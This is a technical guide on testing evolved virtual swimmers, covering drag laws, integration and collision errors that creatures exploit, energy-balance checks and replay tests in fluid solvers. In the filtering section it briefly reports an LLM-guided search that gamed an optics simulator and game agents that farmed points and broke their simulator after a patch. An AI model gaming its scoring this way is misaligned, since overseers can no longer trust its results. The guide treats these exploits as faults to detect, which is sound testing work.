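The population was only 20, and evolution ran separately on land and in water for 100 generations each. That is at most about 2,000 tests in each environment, less than a tenth as many as in a long Sims run. Larger populations improved faster but ended up with similar behavior, which suggests that good controllers for this body were easy to find.

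On land, the salamander walked by alternating its left and right legs and swinging its body from side to side. In water, its legs contributed little, and it swam by sweeping its tail sideways. Yamamoto and colleagues plotted the torques at three joints. On land all three were out of step, but in water two were nearly in step. A real salamander swims with a wave that travels along its body, which requires successive joints to bend at different times. The plot therefore suggests a stiffer, more paddle-like sweep, although joints can bend at different times even when their torques coincide.

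Since the designers copied the tail from a real animal, the result shows only that the tail was the most useful part of that body under the quadratic law. Yamamoto and colleagues also gave the body an oddly low density of 300 kilograms per cubic metre, less than a third that of water, and their model includes buoyancy. In water of ordinary density, such a body would float strongly upward, which a real salamander does not do.

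### Selection by food and mating

Ventrella based selection on food and mating instead of a score. A typical run of *Sexual Swimmers* begins with 1,000 random swimmers packed close together among 3,000 bits of food. A swimmer normally looks for a mate, but when its energy runs low it looks for food instead. Swimmers that waste energy therefore spend more of their lives eating and less mating. In Ventrella's later program *Gene Pool*, each parent gives half of its energy to its offspring.

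Most of the first generation die without reproducing. A few pockets of competent swimmers then spread through the pond, and one or two groups usually take over. In one run, four-limbed swimmers competed with two-limbed swimmers that used an undulating stroke. Two of the four limbs provided most of the propulsion, while the others moved erratically and probably got in the way. The four-limbed group lasted for more than 100,000 time steps before the undulating swimmers replaced it. Many late populations consisted of eel-like swimmers with a single limb.

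Ventrella judged efficiency by eye in *Sexual Swimmers*, but a 1998 follow-up, *Attractiveness vs. Efficiency*, includes a measured efficiency curve. In most runs without mate preferences, average efficiency kept rising for 100,000 to 500,000 steps after the early population boom, then levelled off. The swimmer chosen to illustrate one of these runs was a paddler that propelled itself mainly with two parts, so selection did not always favour eel-like swimmers.

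*Sexual Swimmers* calculates energy use from total force, so it understates the extra energy needed to swim faster. The work done each second is force multiplied by speed. Under the linear law, a limb that beats twice as fast meets twice the force and does four times the work per second. If the swimmer also travels twice as fast, the journey takes half as long. The real energy used on the journey doubles, but the simulation calculates the same amount as before.

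Mate choice also affects which strokes evolve. According to *Animated Artificial Life*, Ventrella's overview of these projects, a preference for long bodies led to long swimmers that undulated gently or beat a tiny fin at the back. A preference for widely spread bodies led to a stroke in which the swimmer opened wide before each push. When Ventrella made the swimmers in *Gene Pool* prefer still mates, many populations split into a nearly motionless majority and a few fast swimmers with whip-like tails. The fast swimmers did most of the breeding. Finding out which strokes the water model favours therefore requires turning mate preferences off.

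Undulation can also be the most successful stroke when the simulated fluid moves. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for elastic filaments in a two-dimensional fluid with two-way coupling, scoring them only on how far they travelled. The best swimmers mostly moved in sinusoidal waves. This makes it less likely that Ventrella's eels were just a product of the drag law, but a filament is already shaped like an eel and has few other ways to swim.

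The same team also ran a search that keeps the best swimmer of each type instead of one overall winner. It sorted swimmers by how much they bent and stretched, and found more undulators and a circular creature that paddled with flippers. A single Sims run would probably have lost the paddler as its population converged on one stroke.

### What to record for later tests

The most direct way to check an evolved stroke later is to replay it unchanged in another fluid model. The winning genes and a video are not enough for this, so the builder should also save the angle and torque of every joint throughout the original run. In a fluid model that includes added mass, replaying the torques may produce a smaller sweep, while replaying the angles may require more torque than the muscles can supply. A controller that responds to joint angles, like those of Sims and Yamamoto, may also change its rhythm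 in the new fluid, so the builder should save the controller too.

The log should include the size, mass and shape of every part in physical units, along with the fluid's density and the drag coefficients. Without these, nobody can set up the same swimmer in a full fluid solver. The log should also include the time step and integration method, because an arithmetic error can look like a good stroke.

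The program should record each face's velocity and the force on it, so that a builder can see which faces produce the thrust and whether they push on water that another limb has just disturbed. The files are small. A ten-block creature has 60 faces, and three components each of velocity and force make 360 numbers per sample. At 100 samples a second, a ten-second test takes about 1.5 megabytes, so recordings of the best creature from each of 100 generations would take about 150 megabytes.

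Energy needs a consistent definition. Ventrella used total force, Corucci and colleagues used the percentage of muscle, and Tensen and colleagues used changes in the angles and lengths that the controller requested. None of these is mechanical work, so they can't be used to compare the efficiency of swimmers from different projects. For jointed creatures, the program can calculate work by multiplying each joint's torque by its angular speed and adding up the results over time. For soft creatures, it can multiply each muscle's force by its rate of length change and add up the results in the same way.

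The builder should also keep some of the slower swimmers, especially those with different strokes, because the speed ranking may change in moving water. Saving the random seed and final stroke of every run, including the failures, would let the builder count how often each stroke evolved, which Sims's results don't report.

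## Ruling out time-step and collision errors

If a simulated swimmer shakes a small fin and shoots through the water, the program may be using time steps too long for the forces involved, which causes integration errors. It may also have a bug, for instance in its collision code. Or it may calculate the drag law correctly, but the law itself may be wrong for water. These faults can look identical on screen, so a builder has to rule out the first two before drawing conclusions about the drag model.

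### Free energy from twitching

Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. The program calculates the acceleration at the start of each step and assumes that it stays the same until the end. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that this worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate in faster motion. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which in effect gave them free energy and moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

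The account gives no step length or part sizes. The following calculation is an illustration, not Sims's own analysis, of how Euler's method can turn drag into a source of energy. Take a part of mass m that moves broadside at velocity v. The linear law gives a resisting force of kAv, so after a step of length Δt the new velocity is

v′ = (1 − kAΔt/m) v

Real drag slows a part but never reverses it. The formula behaves this way only while kAΔt/m is less than 1. If the value is between 1 and 2, the part reverses at every step but still slows down, and if it is above 2, the part reverses and speeds up.

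Suppose the part has a mass of 0.001 kilograms and kA is 0.1 newton-seconds per metre. With a time step of 1/30 second, each step multiplies the velocity by about −2.3. A part drifting at 0.1 metres a second moves backward at 0.23 metres a second after one step, and reaches about 3 metres a second after four. With a time step of 1/150 second, the multiplier is about 0.33 and the velocity shrinks toward zero.

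The simulation fails first on small parts because drag grows with area, while mass grows with volume. Halving every dimension of a part cuts its area to a quarter and its mass to an eighth, which doubles kAΔt/m. A simulator can therefore work well for a creature's trunk but fail for a tiny fin.

Under the quadratic law, the limit also depends on speed. Euler's method makes the motion grow when

|v| > 4m/(ρCAΔt)

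The simulation of a flat plate as dense as the water becomes unstable above a speed of 4d/(CΔt), where d is the plate's thickness, C is the drag coefficient and Δt is the time step. With a drag coefficient of 1.5, the limit for a plate 2 millimetres thick is 0.16 metres a second at a step of 1/30 second, and 0.8 metres a second at 1/150 second. Above the limit, the error grows with each step. At the longer step, a plate that starts at 0.2 metres a second reaches 7.7 metres a second in three steps.

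Sims used the linear law, and its limit doesn't depend on speed, so the illustration explains why small parts caused trouble but not why fast motion did. Rotation may partly explain the trouble with fast motion. According to MuJoCo's documentation, fast-spinning bodies can gain energy when a program calculates gyroscopic forces, which arise from the spin itself, using only the velocity at the start of each step.

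### Better ways to take a step

By the time Sims published the work, the simulator used the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the acceleration several times within a step, uses an extra sample to estimate the error, and adjusts the step length accordingly. It typically took one to five steps per 1/30-second frame, and the two step lengths in the illustration come from that range. Sims warned that energy leaks and even round-off errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures."

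The table shows how different methods change the velocity of the one-gram part in a single step under the linear law. A minus sign means the part reverses direction.

| Method | Multiplier at 1/30 s | Multiplier at 1/150 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Euler | −2.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 2.19 | 0.51 |
| Implicit | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Runge–Kutta is very accurate at the shorter step but unstable at the longer one, so Sims's improvement depended on the error estimate as well as the better formula.

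Many current engines use semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses it to update the position. MuJoCo's documentation calls it strictly better than the original method. But if the program still calculates drag from the old velocity, the limit for drag does not change. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another physics engine, describes this scheme and warns that long steps make instability more likely with damping or stiff springs.

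An implicit method uses the drag at the end of the step instead. For the linear law, this means dividing the velocity by 1 + kAΔt/m, which can't reverse the part or speed it up. This is the safest choice for drag, but it can still be inaccurate. At the longer step, it leaves the part with 23 percent of its speed instead of the correct figure of under 4 percent. A small fin would then meet too little resistance, even though the simulation would look stable.

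### Creatures that hit themselves

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it brought the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way. Other creatures in Sims's runs grew paddle-like appendages and travelled by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly. Sims later shared outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

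When two parts of a body collide, they push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the collision can't change the body's total momentum. To test a swimmer, the builder can turn off the drag, leave gravity off and run the stroke from rest. With nothing to push against, the creature's centre of mass should stay still, however violently the limbs move. If it moves, the error is in the joints or collisions. The stiffest of Corucci and colleagues' soft swimmers, which vibrated by colliding with themselves, would be good candidates for this test.

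Collision bugs still turn up in widely used engines. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, investigated simulated robot tests in which objects flew out of their containers. In one test, a robot released a can inside a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in a single step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The engine, PhysX, treated small triangles in its distance calculation as if they had no area, so it reported overlaps of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching and removed each overlap in one step. When the team ran 20 of these false contacts through a version with a smaller threshold for treating triangles this way, all 20 disappeared, and the depths of four real contacts did not change.

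A shorter time step would probably make this kind of bug worse. Moving an object 21.5 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres a second, and moving it the same distance in a 2-millisecond step takes twice that. More solver iterations did not help either. When Zhou and colleagues increased them in a stress test, the typical speed at which the can left the basket rose from 8.8 to 16.8 metres a second.

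Some exploits combine a long time step with a collision. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that small creatures were more stable. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the engine's corrective push added energy that let the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the step calculation. If the step length depends on the creature's shape, evolution can change the step by changing the shape, so it is safer to set the step from an estimate of the error, as Sims did.

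### Checking a finished stroke

The easiest check is to halve the time step and run the stroke again. If the stroke doesn't rely on time-step error, the creature's speed should hardly change. *Exploring Complex Dynamical Systems via Nonconvex Optimization* (2023), a study of optimized simulations that used Euler's method, cut the step by a factor of 100 and found the same results. In a simulator that runs in real time, the same cut would make a ten-second swimming test take about 17 minutes, which is practical for a few winners but not for a whole population.

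Sims's neurons updated twice in every simulation step, so shortening the step would also make their signals travel faster and change the stroke. Keeping the controller on its original clock or replaying the recorded torques avoids this. Collisions can magnify tiny differences, so the distance covered is a better comparison than the exact path. As the step shrinks, the distance should settle on one value. With Euler's method, the remaining error roughly halves each time the step is halved. If the distance keeps growing or jumps around, a collision bug is more likely.

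The next check is an energy balance. With gravity off, the work done by the muscles since the start of the test must equal

drag losses + change in kinetic energy + change in spring energy + losses in joints and collisions

If the right-hand side is larger, the simulator has created energy. A small discrepancy that shrinks as the time step gets smaller is normal, but a large one means the creature's speed is unreliable.

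The program should calculate drag losses directly from the force law. In the first long step of the illustration, the one-gram part gains 22 microjoules of kinetic energy. Under the linear law, drag removes energy at a rate of kAv², so the part should have lost about 33 microjoules over the step at its starting speed. The energy balance is therefore off by about 56 microjoules. If the program instead calculates the rate of loss by multiplying the drag force by the average of the old and new velocities, the energy balances exactly, and the only sign of the error is that drag adds 22 microjoules to the part. The builder should treat any step in which drag adds energy as a fault.

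Checking the energy balance also exposes some coding errors that a shorter time step would miss. If a programmer writes vₙ² instead of |vₙ|vₙ in the quadratic law, drag pushes a retreating surface in the direction it is already moving and adds energy. According to MuJoCo's documentation, badly chosen joint-damping coefficients can also add energy, and users are responsible for avoiding them. The test without drag is still necessary because an energy balance can miss a collision that changes the creature's momentum but not its energy.

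The builder should then switch the muscles off in mid-stroke. The creature may coast, and a bent spring or squeezed soft body may briefly speed it up, but the sum of its kinetic and spring energy should never rise. Switching off in mid-stroke is better than starting from rest, because a fault like the one in the illustration only amplifies existing motion. The small part in the illustration would keep shaking harder with the muscles off.

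Finally, the builder should look for parts that reverse at every step. Such a part completes a cycle every two steps, or 15 times a second with a step of 1/30 second. If halving the step doubles the frequency of the shaking, the simulator is causing it, because a rhythm from the controller would keep its frequency. The builder has to log every step for this test, at least for a second or so, because video can miss the cause. Zhou and colleagues' can took off between two camera frames, so the recording showed it flying but not what had launched it.

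### Filtering during the run

Checking only the winners can waste a run, because a creature that exploits simulation errors may take over the population long before the run ends. Taylor and Massey, who used the quadratic law with a step of 0.05 seconds, found that some creatures moved too violently for their physics engine and blew apart. Their program stopped testing any creature that caused too many engine warnings or reached a suspiciously high velocity. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) describes a stricter program that discarded bodies prone to numerical instability before testing them.

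These filters catch creatures that fail in obvious ways, but they can easily miss one that gains a little energy with each twitch and loses it again to drag on the rest of its body. The second kind is more likely to win. An energy balance is worth adding to every test, since the program already calculates the forces and velocities and would need only a few more multiplications per step.

Fixing one fault and resuming the search may reveal another. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), an AI-guided search for solar structures got extremely high scores by using parts that floated in mid-air and by exploiting the coarse steps of an optics simulator. The researchers repeatedly ran the search, inspected the winners, and corrected the score or the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes game-playing agents that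 farmed points from their opponents' regenerating shields and, after a patch, broke the simulator itself. A builder who repairs the collision code should therefore repeat all the checks on the next set of winners.

### Faults that pass every check

A program can solve the wrong equations accurately. If the drag constant is twice what the builder intended, the energy still balances and shortening the time step doesn't change the result. Comparing the program's output with a hand calculation, such as the one for the 10-centimetre plate under the quadratic law, reveals the mistake. A program that applies a single force at the centre of a turning paddle can also pass these checks, and the error appears only when the paddle's surface is divided into more patches.

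The checks also don't test whether water behaves as the drag law assumes. The small, fast flutter in the simulator of Maloney and colleagues looks much like the twitching of Sims's early swimmers, but it doesn't depend on numerical error. Their thrust formula would favor it even with a perfect integrator. The builder has to change the drag law to find out whether a stroke like this depends on it.

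## Finding which strokes depend on the drag law

Once a stroke has passed the numerical checks, the builder can change the drag law and see whether the creature still swims. Sims reported no runs under a second drag law, so the following figures for the watersnake, the paddles and the other strokes come from calculations on idealized versions, not from published tests of evolved creatures.

### Watersnakes

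Suppose a snake swims forward at speed U relative to still water while a wave travels backward along its body at speed V relative to the snake. Both speeds are measured along the straight line in which the snake swims. Where the body has slope s, the wave moves it sideways at speed Vs. For gentle slopes, the body there has a normal velocity of (V − U)s and a tangential velocity of U + Vs².

Let cₙ and cₜ be the normal and tangential drag per unit of length and speed under a linear law. The normal drag pushes the snake forward with a force of cₙ(V − U)s² per unit length, and the tangential drag holds it back with cₜ(U + Vs²). At a steady speed the two balance on average. Writing b for the mean of s² gives

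cₙ(V − U)b = cₜ(U + bV)

and therefore

U/V = b(cₙ − cₜ)/(cₜ + b cₙ)

The derivation assumes that the snake has no head, moves forward at constant speed, and neither rotates nor recoils sideways. It also assumes that no part of the body disturbs the water around another. Pak and Lauga (2014), in *Theoretical models in low-Reynolds-number locomotion*, make the same assumption about rotation and note that it works well when the body is many wavelengths long. A short snake made of a few blocks would swing its front end from side to side and probably swim more slowly.

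When b = 0.2, the wave's height above the centreline is a tenth of its length. The snake then swims at 0.14 of the wave speed if cₙ is twice cₜ, and at 0.6 if cₙ is ten times cₜ. The formula in *Shape of optimal active flagella* (2013), which does not require gentle slopes but fixes the ratio at 2, also gives 0.14 for this wave. Pak and Lauga's own result, U/V = b(cₙ/cₜ − 1), is simpler because they drop the term b cₙ. Their result is accurate for very small waves, but at a ratio of 10 it gives this snake a speed 1.8 times that of its wave.

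With no tangential drag, U equals V for any wave height, under the quadratic law too. Every point slides along its own tangent, as if the snake were moving through a rigid tube, so no surface has a normal velocity. Ventrella's swimmers come close to this case because their line segments have no end faces and no drag along their length. The eel-like swimmers that took over many of Ventrella's ponds may have succeeded partly because this drag was missing.

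Only the end faces of Sims's blocks slow the watersnake down. If only the head and tail ends are open to the water, the effective ratio of normal to tangential drag in a snake of square cross-section is its length divided by its width. The snake then swims at 0.4 of the wave speed when this ratio is 5, at 0.6 when it is 10, and at 0.76 when it is 20. Adding segments therefore increases speed more under Sims's law than it would in water. For a very thin filament at the scale of bacteria, the drag ratio is 2 at any length, although *Life in Complex Fluids* (2022) gives 4.1 for swimming near walls.

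A small programming choice can remove this advantage. Sims applied drag only to exposed surfaces. If a re-implementation also applies it to the covered faces between the blocks, a chain of cubes has as much drag lengthwise as sideways. The ratio is then 1, and the snake does not move forward. Making the blocks twice as long as they are wide brings the ratio back to 2 and the speed to 0.14.

Some real animals move almost without slipping. Nematode worms on agar gel lie in shallow grooves that stop them sliding sideways, and according to *Enhanced Caenorhabditis elegans Locomotion in a Structured Microfluidic Environment*, their speed equals wavelength times frequency, so U = V. *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* uses a drag ratio of 1.5 for the same worm in water and 40 on agar. With b = 0.2, the formula gives U/V = 0.08 in water and 0.87 on agar.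 In the model of *Robust undulatory locomotion through neuromechanical adjustments in a dissipative medium*, with a ratio of 70, the worm's track begins to follow the shape of its body. A long watersnake under Sims's law moves more like a worm crawling on gel than one swimming.

The quadratic law is the appropriate one for a fish-sized snake. With the end faces as the only lengthwise resistance, the same force balance gives the 10-to-1 snake a swimming speed of about 0.40 of the wave speed, instead of 0.6. Adding friction at the level of a smooth 10-centimetre plate lowers this to 0.38. *Separability of drag and thrust in undulatory animals and machines* (2014) gives a wave speed of about 22 centimetres a second and a swimming speed of about 9.5 for a ribbon-shaped fin in water, a ratio of 0.43. The agreement is partly luck, since a fin is not a chain of blocks and its wave has a different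 slope, but it suggests that the quadratic estimate is not absurd.

Undulation still works under much larger changes to the drag law. Sand resists a slow body about as strongly as a fast one, yet *Characteristics of undulatory locomotion in granular media* (2015) finds that undulating through it is qualitatively similar to undulating through a viscous fluid. The stroke only needs more resistance sideways than lengthwise. If cₜ is larger than cₙ, the formula turns negative and the snake travels in the same direction as its wave. *Efficient sliding locomotion of three-link bodies* (2020) mentions the marine worm *Nereis* as a possible example, since its bristles increase the resistance along its body.

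### Paddles that go out and back

Consider a flat paddle that sweeps broadside in one direction and returns broadside along the same path, on a body that something holds still. The force on it over a short time, multiplied by that time, is the impulse. Under the linear law the paddle covers a small distance dx in a time dx/v, so the impulse is

kAv × dx/v = kA dx

When drag is proportional to speed, a fast sweep produces a large force for a short time and a slow sweep produces a small force for a long time, so the total impulse is the same. The return stroke therefore cancels the power stroke exactly, whatever the speed of each.

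Under the quadratic law, the impulse over a short distance dx is proportional to v dx, so the net impulse from a power stroke and a return stroke of equal length is proportional to the difference between their speeds. The square plate 10 centimetres across, moving 20 centimetres at 1 metre a second, meets 7.5 newtons of drag for 0.2 seconds, an impulse of 1.5 newton-seconds. Returning at 0.5 metres a second, it meets 1.875 newtons for 0.4 seconds, or 0.75 newton-seconds, which cancels half of the impulse from the power stroke. Some evolved flyers stay up the same way, by flapping down fast and up slowly.

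If drag is proportional to speed to the power p, the impulse from a stroke of fixed length is proportional to speed to the power p − 1. When p is below 1, a slow stroke therefore delivers more impulse than a fast one, and the creature moves in the opposite direction from when p is above 1. In sand, where p is close to zero, a creature that paddles fast and returns slowly would go backward.

Letting the body move does not help much. As the body moves forward, the paddle moves more slowly through the water in its power stroke and meets more drag on its return. At the speeds above, even with no drag on the body, the paddler cannot exceed 0.12 metres a second under the quadratic law. Under the linear law, a paddle on a steadily moving body slows it down over a full stroke.

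Biologists and physicists call the linear result the scallop theorem, after a lecture by Edward Purcell. Lauga (2010) states in *Life around the scallop theorem* that a swimmer without inertia in a viscous fluid ends each cycle where it began if its sequence of shapes is the same forward and backward, however fast it moves through either half. In *A rigorous proof of the scallop theorem and a finite mass effect*, Ishimoto and Yamada (2011) proved this for swimmers that also rotate. The argument also applies to Sims's law because every force in that law is proportional to velocity, but the argument fails for tapered paddles if the program applies drag only to advancing faces.

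At least one early project on evolved creatures took the theorem into account. In 1994, the year of Sims's work, Dorin and Martin evolved simulated microbes in *A Model of Protozoan Movement for Artificial Life*. They ruled out ordinary rowing because a slow return stroke would exactly undo the power stroke, and they gave each piece of a tentacle tangential as well as normal drag.

Under a linear drag law, an out-and-back stroke can move a body that has mass and is free to move. Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Lauga (2008), in *Reciprocal locomotion of dense swimmers in Stokes flow*, calculated the motion of a scallop made of two thin rods joined by a hinge, using a linear law and ignoring any flow between the rods. They found that a scallop with mass creeps forward, hinge first. If the rods are ten times as long as their radius and swing 17 degrees either way, and the body's inertia is a tenth of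 the viscous drag, their formula gives a drift of at most about 0.3 percent of the tips' top speed. The formula applies only while inertia is weak. For a much heavier scallop starting from rest, Ishimoto and Yamada found that opening slowly and closing quickly moves it in the opposite direction, as in real scallops. Sims's creatures had mass, so an out-and-back paddler could have scored something under the linear law, but its movement would have come from its own inertia.

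A paddle that turns edge-on for its return is much less sensitive to the drag law. If the blade moves at the same speed in both directions, the body's frontal area equals the blade's, and drag on the returning blade is negligible, the creature swims at 0.33 of the blade's speed under the linear law and 0.41 under the quadratic one. Even at the scale of bacteria, a thin rod that returns lengthwise keeps about half the impulse of its power stroke. According to *Pleobot* (2023), which describes a robotic swimming leg, krill and similar animals also spread their legs to the largest area for the power stroke and reduce that area for the recovery.

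Bending can take the place of turning in a stroke. Lauga explains that a flexible filament, moved up and down at one end, curves one way as it rises and the other way as it falls, so it can swim where a rigid one can't. The effect is strongest near the frequency at which drag and springiness balance. This probably explains how the passive tentacles in Corucci and colleagues' work could push, so a different drag coefficient would change the frequency at which they push best.

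It is harder to tell whether the rear piston in the same study depends on the drag law. Its muscles swell and shrink smoothly, so it moves out and back at about the same speed, and a flat face of constant area would produce no net thrust on a body held still. But the voxels at its tip can swell at a different point in the cycle from those that drive it. If the face is wide while it pushes and narrow while it returns, the piston works like a paddle turned edge-on for the return stroke. Logging the face's area and velocity would show whether this happens.

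### Rows of flippers

Under per-face drag, each flipper adds its full thrust, so on a body held still the total grows without limit as evolution adds flippers. The swimming speed does have a limit, because a flipper can't push the body forward faster than its own blade moves backward. For flippers that return edge-on under the quadratic law, spending half their time on the power stroke at speed v,

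U/v = 1/(1 + √(2/n))

where n is the combined area of the blades divided by the frontal area of the body. The speed is 0.41 of the blade speed when n is 1, 0.59 when it is 4, and 0.88 when it is 100. The search can keep collecting small gains by repeating the flipper node.

Dorin and Martin recognized in 1994 that the forces of closely packed cilia, the tiny hairs that many microbes swim with, can't simply be added. They added the forces of individual cilia only when the cilia were few and far apart. For dense rows, they used a formula based on the wave that the tips form, which sets the organism's swimming speed in their program regardless of how many cilia it has.

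Because a per-face model omits wakes, one flipper influences another only by speeding up or slowing down the shared body. The order in which the flippers beat therefore makes little difference, apart from the benefit of a steadier speed. In water, the order matters a great deal. *Hydrodynamics of metachronal paddling* (Ford, Lai and colleagues, 2019) measured the flow around a row of robotic paddles that beat one after another. Vortices from neighbouring paddles combined into large angled jets, and delays in the range that Antarctic krill use produced the most momentum.

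*Going around the bend to understand the role of leg coalescence* cites evidence that one leg's wake can increase the thrust of the next, depending on spacing and timing. Halving the thrust of every flipper behind the leading one is therefore only a rough test and does not correct for the effects of wakes.

The spacing between paddles can even reverse the best stroke order. In *Optimizing Metachronal Paddling with Reinforcement Learning at Low Reynolds Number* (2025), a program learned to swim with three paddles in a viscous fluid. It learned a back-to-front stroke when the paddles were close together, reaching a speed of 0.0548 in the study's units, and a front-to-back stroke when they were 3.5 times as far apart, reaching 0.0440. Per-face drag could hardly produce this result, because the force it gives each paddle does not depend on the distance to the others.

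### Wagging and sculling

A creature with a rigid tail on one hinge has only one way to change shape, so by the scallop theorem it can't swim under the linear law without inertia. Under the quadratic law, an even tail beat still produces no net thrust while the body is held still, because the tail pulls the body backward as it swings outward and pushes it forward by the same amount as it swings in. To swim with an even beat, the creature needs its body to recoil out of step with its tail, and that recoil depends on the creature's mass.

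Sims found many tail waggers, and some may have worked this way. Others may have had two or more joints that bent at different times, so that the tail moved like a short watersnake. The salamander of Yamamoto and colleagues could also belong to either group, since its tail joints may have bent nearly in step.

Added mass gives a wagging tail another source of thrust. Under Lighthill's elongated-body theory, which treats a fish as a slender body in a frictionless fluid, the average thrust of a travelling wave is

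½ m b (V² − U²)

Here m is the added mass per unit length at the end of the tail. *How fish power swimming* (2018) takes it as ρπH²/4 for a tail of depth H. For b = 0.2, a drag coefficient of 1.5 and a swimming speed of 0.40 times the wave speed, the added-mass thrust is about 2.3H/L times the thrust from quadratic drag, where L is the length of the body. Added mass contributes about a quarter as much thrust as drag when L is 10H, and about as much when L is 2.5H.

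In published models of flexible swimmers, the answer also depends on depth. *Resistive thrust production can be as crucial as added mass mechanisms* (2015) argues that drag can be an important source of thrust. In *Modelling of an actuated elastic swimmer* (2017), added mass supplies most of the thrust when the driven end only pitches, except in very thin swimmers. When that end moves up and down instead, drag supplies most of the thrust away from the resonant frequencies.

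Thrust from drag grows with every segment that joins the wave, whereas thrust from added mass, in Lighthill's theory, depends on the depth and motion of the tail's end. Selection would therefore favour a deep tail fin more strongly if the simulation included added mass, and a longer snake if it didn't.

For sculling blades, which sweep sideways at a slant, the drag law mainly affects which angle works best. On a body held still, the forward push under the linear law is proportional to sin α cos α, where α is the angle between the blade and its path, and peaks at 45 degrees. Under the quadratic law it is proportional to sin²α cos α and peaks at about 55 degrees. A real fin gets useful lift at much shallower angles and usually stalls before 45 degrees. A sculler evolved under per-face drag would probably still move in water, but with its blades set too steeply.

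### Changing the law and ranking the swimmers again

The builder can turn these calculations into replay tests on the saved population. The first few are best done by replaying the joint angles, which shows how the force law affects a fixed motion. Later tests can replay the torques.

The exponent is the easiest part of the drag law to change. The builder runs each stroke three times, with drag proportional to speed, speed to the power 1.5, and speed squared, choosing the constants to give the same force at the typical speed of the creature's faces. If the body's inertia is small, changing the constant doesn't affect the creature's motion when its joint angles are replayed, because the constant scales thrust and resistance equally. If changing only the constant alters the motion a lot, that suggests inertia matters. Running the stroke with half and double the body mass will confirm this.

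The builder can next add tangential drag, the friction along a surface. A reasonable value is half the broadside drag for the slender parts of a microbe, but only a small fraction of it for a fish-sized creature. If a fish-sized watersnake slows down greatly with this friction added, its stroke probably relied on having none along its sides.

Modeling added mass requires a formula for each part, and the thin-plate and ellipsoid formulas are good enough for a first test. A paddle that moves straight out and back gets no net impulse from added mass over a whole cycle, because it ends at the speed it started with. Replaying the same torques with added mass included may still shorten its stroke.

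To test for shelter, the program can check for another body part close ahead of each moving face and remove the drag on that face if it finds one. Running the stroke with full shelter and with none gives a range of results. For rows of flippers, the builder can also halve the force on all but the leading one. With ten flippers that each have 0.4 of the body's frontal area, the formula for rows shows that this lowers the creature's speed from 0.59 to 0.51 of the blade speed. The creature still swims, but the tenth flipper adds less speed.

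Each test should cover the whole population, not just the winner, because changing the drag law can change the ranking even when every stroke still works. For example, under the linear law, the 10-to-1 watersnake with a wave speed of 1 metre a second swims at 0.60 metres a second, while a paddler whose blade moves at 1 metre a second and returns edge-on swims at 0.33. Under the quadratic law, the paddler is slightly faster, at 0.41 metres a second to the snake's 0.40. A Sims run would have discarded the paddler, although it is at least as good as the snake under the quadratic law, which suits its size. Testing 300 creatures under five versions of the law takes 1,500 tests, a small fraction of the number in an evolutionary run.

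A stroke can reasonably be called robust if it keeps its direction and most of its speed in every test. If it keeps its direction but its speed changes a lot, only its speed depends on the drag law. If it stops or reverses under a plausible change to the law, the stroke itself depends on the law.

| Stroke | Deciding calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle that returns edge-on | 0.33 of blade speed under the linear law, 0.41 under the quadratic | Robust |
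| Watersnake, 10 times as long as wide | 0.6 of wave speed under the linear law, 0.40 under the quadratic, 0.14 at a drag ratio of 2 | Altered in speed only |
| Row of flippers that return edge-on | Later flippers add less when they share water | Altered in speed only |
| Sculling with a slanted blade | Best angle moves from 45 to 55 degrees | Altered in speed only |
| Flat paddle, fast out and slow back | No thrust at exponent 1, reversed below it | Dependent on the law |
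| Rigid tail on one hinge | No thrust under the linear law without inertia | Dependent on the law |

A stroke that depends on the drag law may still work in water. Pak and Lauga describe a rigid flapping tail as useless without inertia but common among larger swimmers, which get their thrust from the inertia of the water. The descriptions of Sims's creatures don't show which ones depend on the law, because "paddling" could mean a blade that turns edge-on or one that doesn't.

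A replay can also overstate how much a stroke depends on the drag law, because the search tuned the motion to another law. When the builders of the model in *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* changed the drag from that of water to that of agar and searched again for the fastest wave, the best body shape changed from a swimming posture to a crawling one, though the worm undulated in both. If a stroke fails its replay, the builder should therefore continue the search for some generations under the new law. If the same kind of stroke recovers, only its tuning depended on the old law. If another kind replaces it, the stroke probably evolved in the first place because of the old law.

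## Re-running evolved swimmers in simulated water

Changing the drag law still leaves the water motionless. To test whether a stroke works in water that can move, a builder has to put the creature in a fluid solver and either run its existing stroke or search for a new one.

### Replaying a stroke and repeating the search

A replay test, which runs the old stroke unchanged, needs only one simulation per creature, so it is practical even with a slow solver. If the creature swims nearly as fast in moving water, its stroke did not depend on the water being still. A poor result is harder to interpret because the stroke may only need retuning.

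A replay also misses strokes that did badly under the drag law, because evolution discards creatures that barely move, including any that would have swum well in water. To find those creatures, the builder has to run a re-optimization test, which repeats the search in the solver and compares the resulting strokes with the original ones. Running the best swimmers from this second search under the old drag law then shows whether the original search could have kept them.

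Separate runs can end with different strokes by chance, so a re-optimization test needs several runs in each fluid. Suppose five runs under drag all produce paddlers and five in the solver all produce undulators. If the fluid made no difference, the probability of such a clean split would be under 1 percent (2 of the 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five). With three runs in each fluid, it would be 10 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. Keeping the evolved body and searching only for a new controller takes less computation, but it can't show whether a different body would do better in moving water.

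For either test to be fair, only the fluid should change. The body needs the same shape, mass and springiness, and the muscles need the same limits, even when the builder replays joint angles.

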